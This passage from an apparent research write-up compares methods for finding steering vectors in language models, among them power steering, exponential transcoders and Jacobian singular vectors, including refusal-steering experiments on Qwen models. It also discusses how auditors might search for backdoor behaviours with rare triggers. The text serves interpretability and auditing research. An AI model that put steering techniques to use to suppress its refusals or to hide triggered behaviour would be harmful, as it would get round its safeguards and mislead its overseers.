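Jaca and colleagues found that small random changes grew in the first few layers and then kept roughly the same length through the middle of the model, so it is less accurate to say that they fade. Trained vectors stand out mainly because they cause a much larger response.

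A large response also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. In the slides for *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) argue that networks built from multiplied layers tend to develop a few large singular values regardless of their training data. One of their examples is a simplified ten-layer network, so the argument may not fully apply to transformers. But it means some high-gain directions could come from the architecture and training, and have no particular meaning.

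*Power Steering* tested more directly whether the unsteered model uses the steering directions. It measured the projection of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's MLP output at the last token onto each steering vector and onto random directions. The projection onto the best vector was 3.7 times as large as onto a random direction for arithmetic like the training prompt, and 0.6 times as large for word problems without mathematics. This suggests that the model does use the direction for arithmetic, though the projection is small, with a cosine below 0.1 in a stream of about 2,000 entries.

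The leading singular vector for the same pair of layers is evidence against the simple version of the explanation. It had a larger gain than the useful vector, but its projection on arithmetic prompts was only a third of the random level. The vector for layers 9 and 18 also had its largest projection, 5.4 times the random level, on the word problems without mathematics. Gain can therefore help find candidate vectors, but other tests are needed to determine what they represent.

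*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gives some independent evidence that high-gain directions can carry content. It computed a Jacobian for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", with the nonlinear parts held fixed. In Qwen 3 8B, the leading singular vectors decoded to words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". These are sensible continuations, but a few examples can't show how common such directions are.

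Mack later proposed a more specific explanation, in which many behaviours depend on shallow circuits spread over several layers. For example, one layer might add a signal that a question calls for working, and a later layer might use it to add a signal that the answer should show its steps. The skip connection carries these signals past the layers in between. Many such circuits in parallel would behave like the one-layer network in deep causal transcoding.

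Some results fit this picture. The exponential transcoder, which allows for nonlinear gates, produced better vectors than the linear one. A ten-layer slice was enough in both a 32-layer and a 64-layer model, as expected if the circuits are short, though Mack spent only a couple of hours on the deeper model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a few directions dominate each layer's Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B, and that the pattern is similar across inputs. This similarity would help a vector from one prompt work on another, but it fits either explanation.

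Other results are harder to reconcile with a neat list of circuits. In one experiment on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 240 of 512 directions produced similar behaviour, and the average absolute cosine between them was 0.36. If they were noisy copies of one true direction, as they might be, averaging them should remove the noise. The average vector scored 9.8 on Mack's logit measure, compared with 7.9 for the typical single vector and 14.2 for the best one. The best vector's higher score weakens the noisy-copy account but doesn't rule it out, because the best of 240 benefits from luck.

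A direct test would measure how much of $\Delta(v)$ the small network reproduces for vectors it was not fitted to. Good steering vectors alone don't show that the network fits well, since a poor model of the whole slice could still yield a few strong directions. Another useful test would add two perpendicular input directions. If the circuits are independent, the change at the target should be close to the sum of the changes each direction produces alone.

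### Whether linear versions are good enough

Mack found linear methods the weakest, while Ayyub and Strand found power steering close to the nonlinear method of April 2024. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Mack | Ayyub and Strand |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen3-14B |
| Nonlinear rival | Exponential transcoder | April 2024 method |
| Behaviour | Refusal | Seven evaluations of behaviour linked to advanced AI risks |
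| Measure | Difference between two logits | First-token logit difference, and judged samples of text |
| Result | Linear weakest | Close on logits, with a modest nonlinear advantage in samples |

The two comparisons used different nonlinear methods, so both results could be right. An exponential transcoder may outperform the April 2024 method by enough to produce a gap that Ayyub and Strand could not observe. The linear versions may also differ. Mack averaged the change over tokens and prompts before taking the Jacobian, while the code in the March 2026 post keeps the change at every token separate. Averaging can cancel a direction that has opposite effects at different tokens.

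The choice of task may also favour one method. Ayyub and Strand say their vectors are easiest to find on prompts where the model is divided between two responses. If small changes mainly shift the model between two answers, a linear method should find that shift easily. The nonlinear search would have more of an advantage if the behaviour appeared only when the vector was long enough to cross a threshold.

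Mack had obtained another negative result in 2024, when the first few leading eigenvectors of the April objective near $v = 0$ had no interesting effect at any length on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B. These eigenvectors are the singular vectors that power steering uses. Power steering had many more chances to succeed because it searched hundreds of pairs of layers and took up to 12 directions from each pair.

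Linear methods were still useful in Mack's results. An approximate linear method, which used the Jacobian of 32 random projections of the target activations, did better than the exact version. Mack recommended trying the approximate method before the exponential transcoder when looking for a single prominent behaviour. The transcoder has a clearer advantage when the aim is to list many behaviours.

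The ICML paper's measure of generated text deserves more weight than its logit measure because people use the text. On that measure, the nonlinear method keeps a modest lead. This supports searching first with power steering, which takes little compute, and then starting nonlinear training from the most promising vectors.

Both methods beat a difference of means in Ayyub and Strand's tests, within each evaluation and when they applied a vector from one evaluation to another. The March post's smaller comparison had a selection problem that is easy to repeat. It chose the best of 12 vectors for each search method by their logits on the evaluation prompts, but had only one difference-of-means vector. As the search methods' vectors got longer, they also stopped the model from giving a clear answer more often, whereas the difference of means never did, even at large sizes.

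### Judging what a search finds

Searching many layers creates many chances for a false discovery. With 630 pairs of layers and 12 vectors per pair, there are 7,560 candidates. If only one in a thousand produced a striking answer on a single prompt by accident, about eight would do so. Any report of the best vector's result should therefore include the number of candidates.

Most of the vectors may also be uninteresting. In one set of 32 that Mack and Turner trained on a single prompt, only four stood out. The sensitivity map may have missed some interesting ones, because only one sign of each singular vector was tested.

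The vectors can also push the residual stream into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. An unusual behaviour in such a state shows that a vector can cause it, but doesn't show that the model would produce it without one. Restricting the search to directions in which ordinary activations vary can help. But a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may depend on a direction that ordinary prompts never use, so an auditor looking for backdoors may prefer an unrestricted search. Finding a normal prompt that produces both the behaviour and similar activations would be stronger evidence that the model can behave this way without a vector.

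None of these objectives includes the behaviour an auditor may care about, so a search can miss it however much compute it uses. When the behaviour is known, optimising for it directly makes more sense. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trained vectors this way and found that some worked across many inputs, including vectors that affected whether a model made up information.
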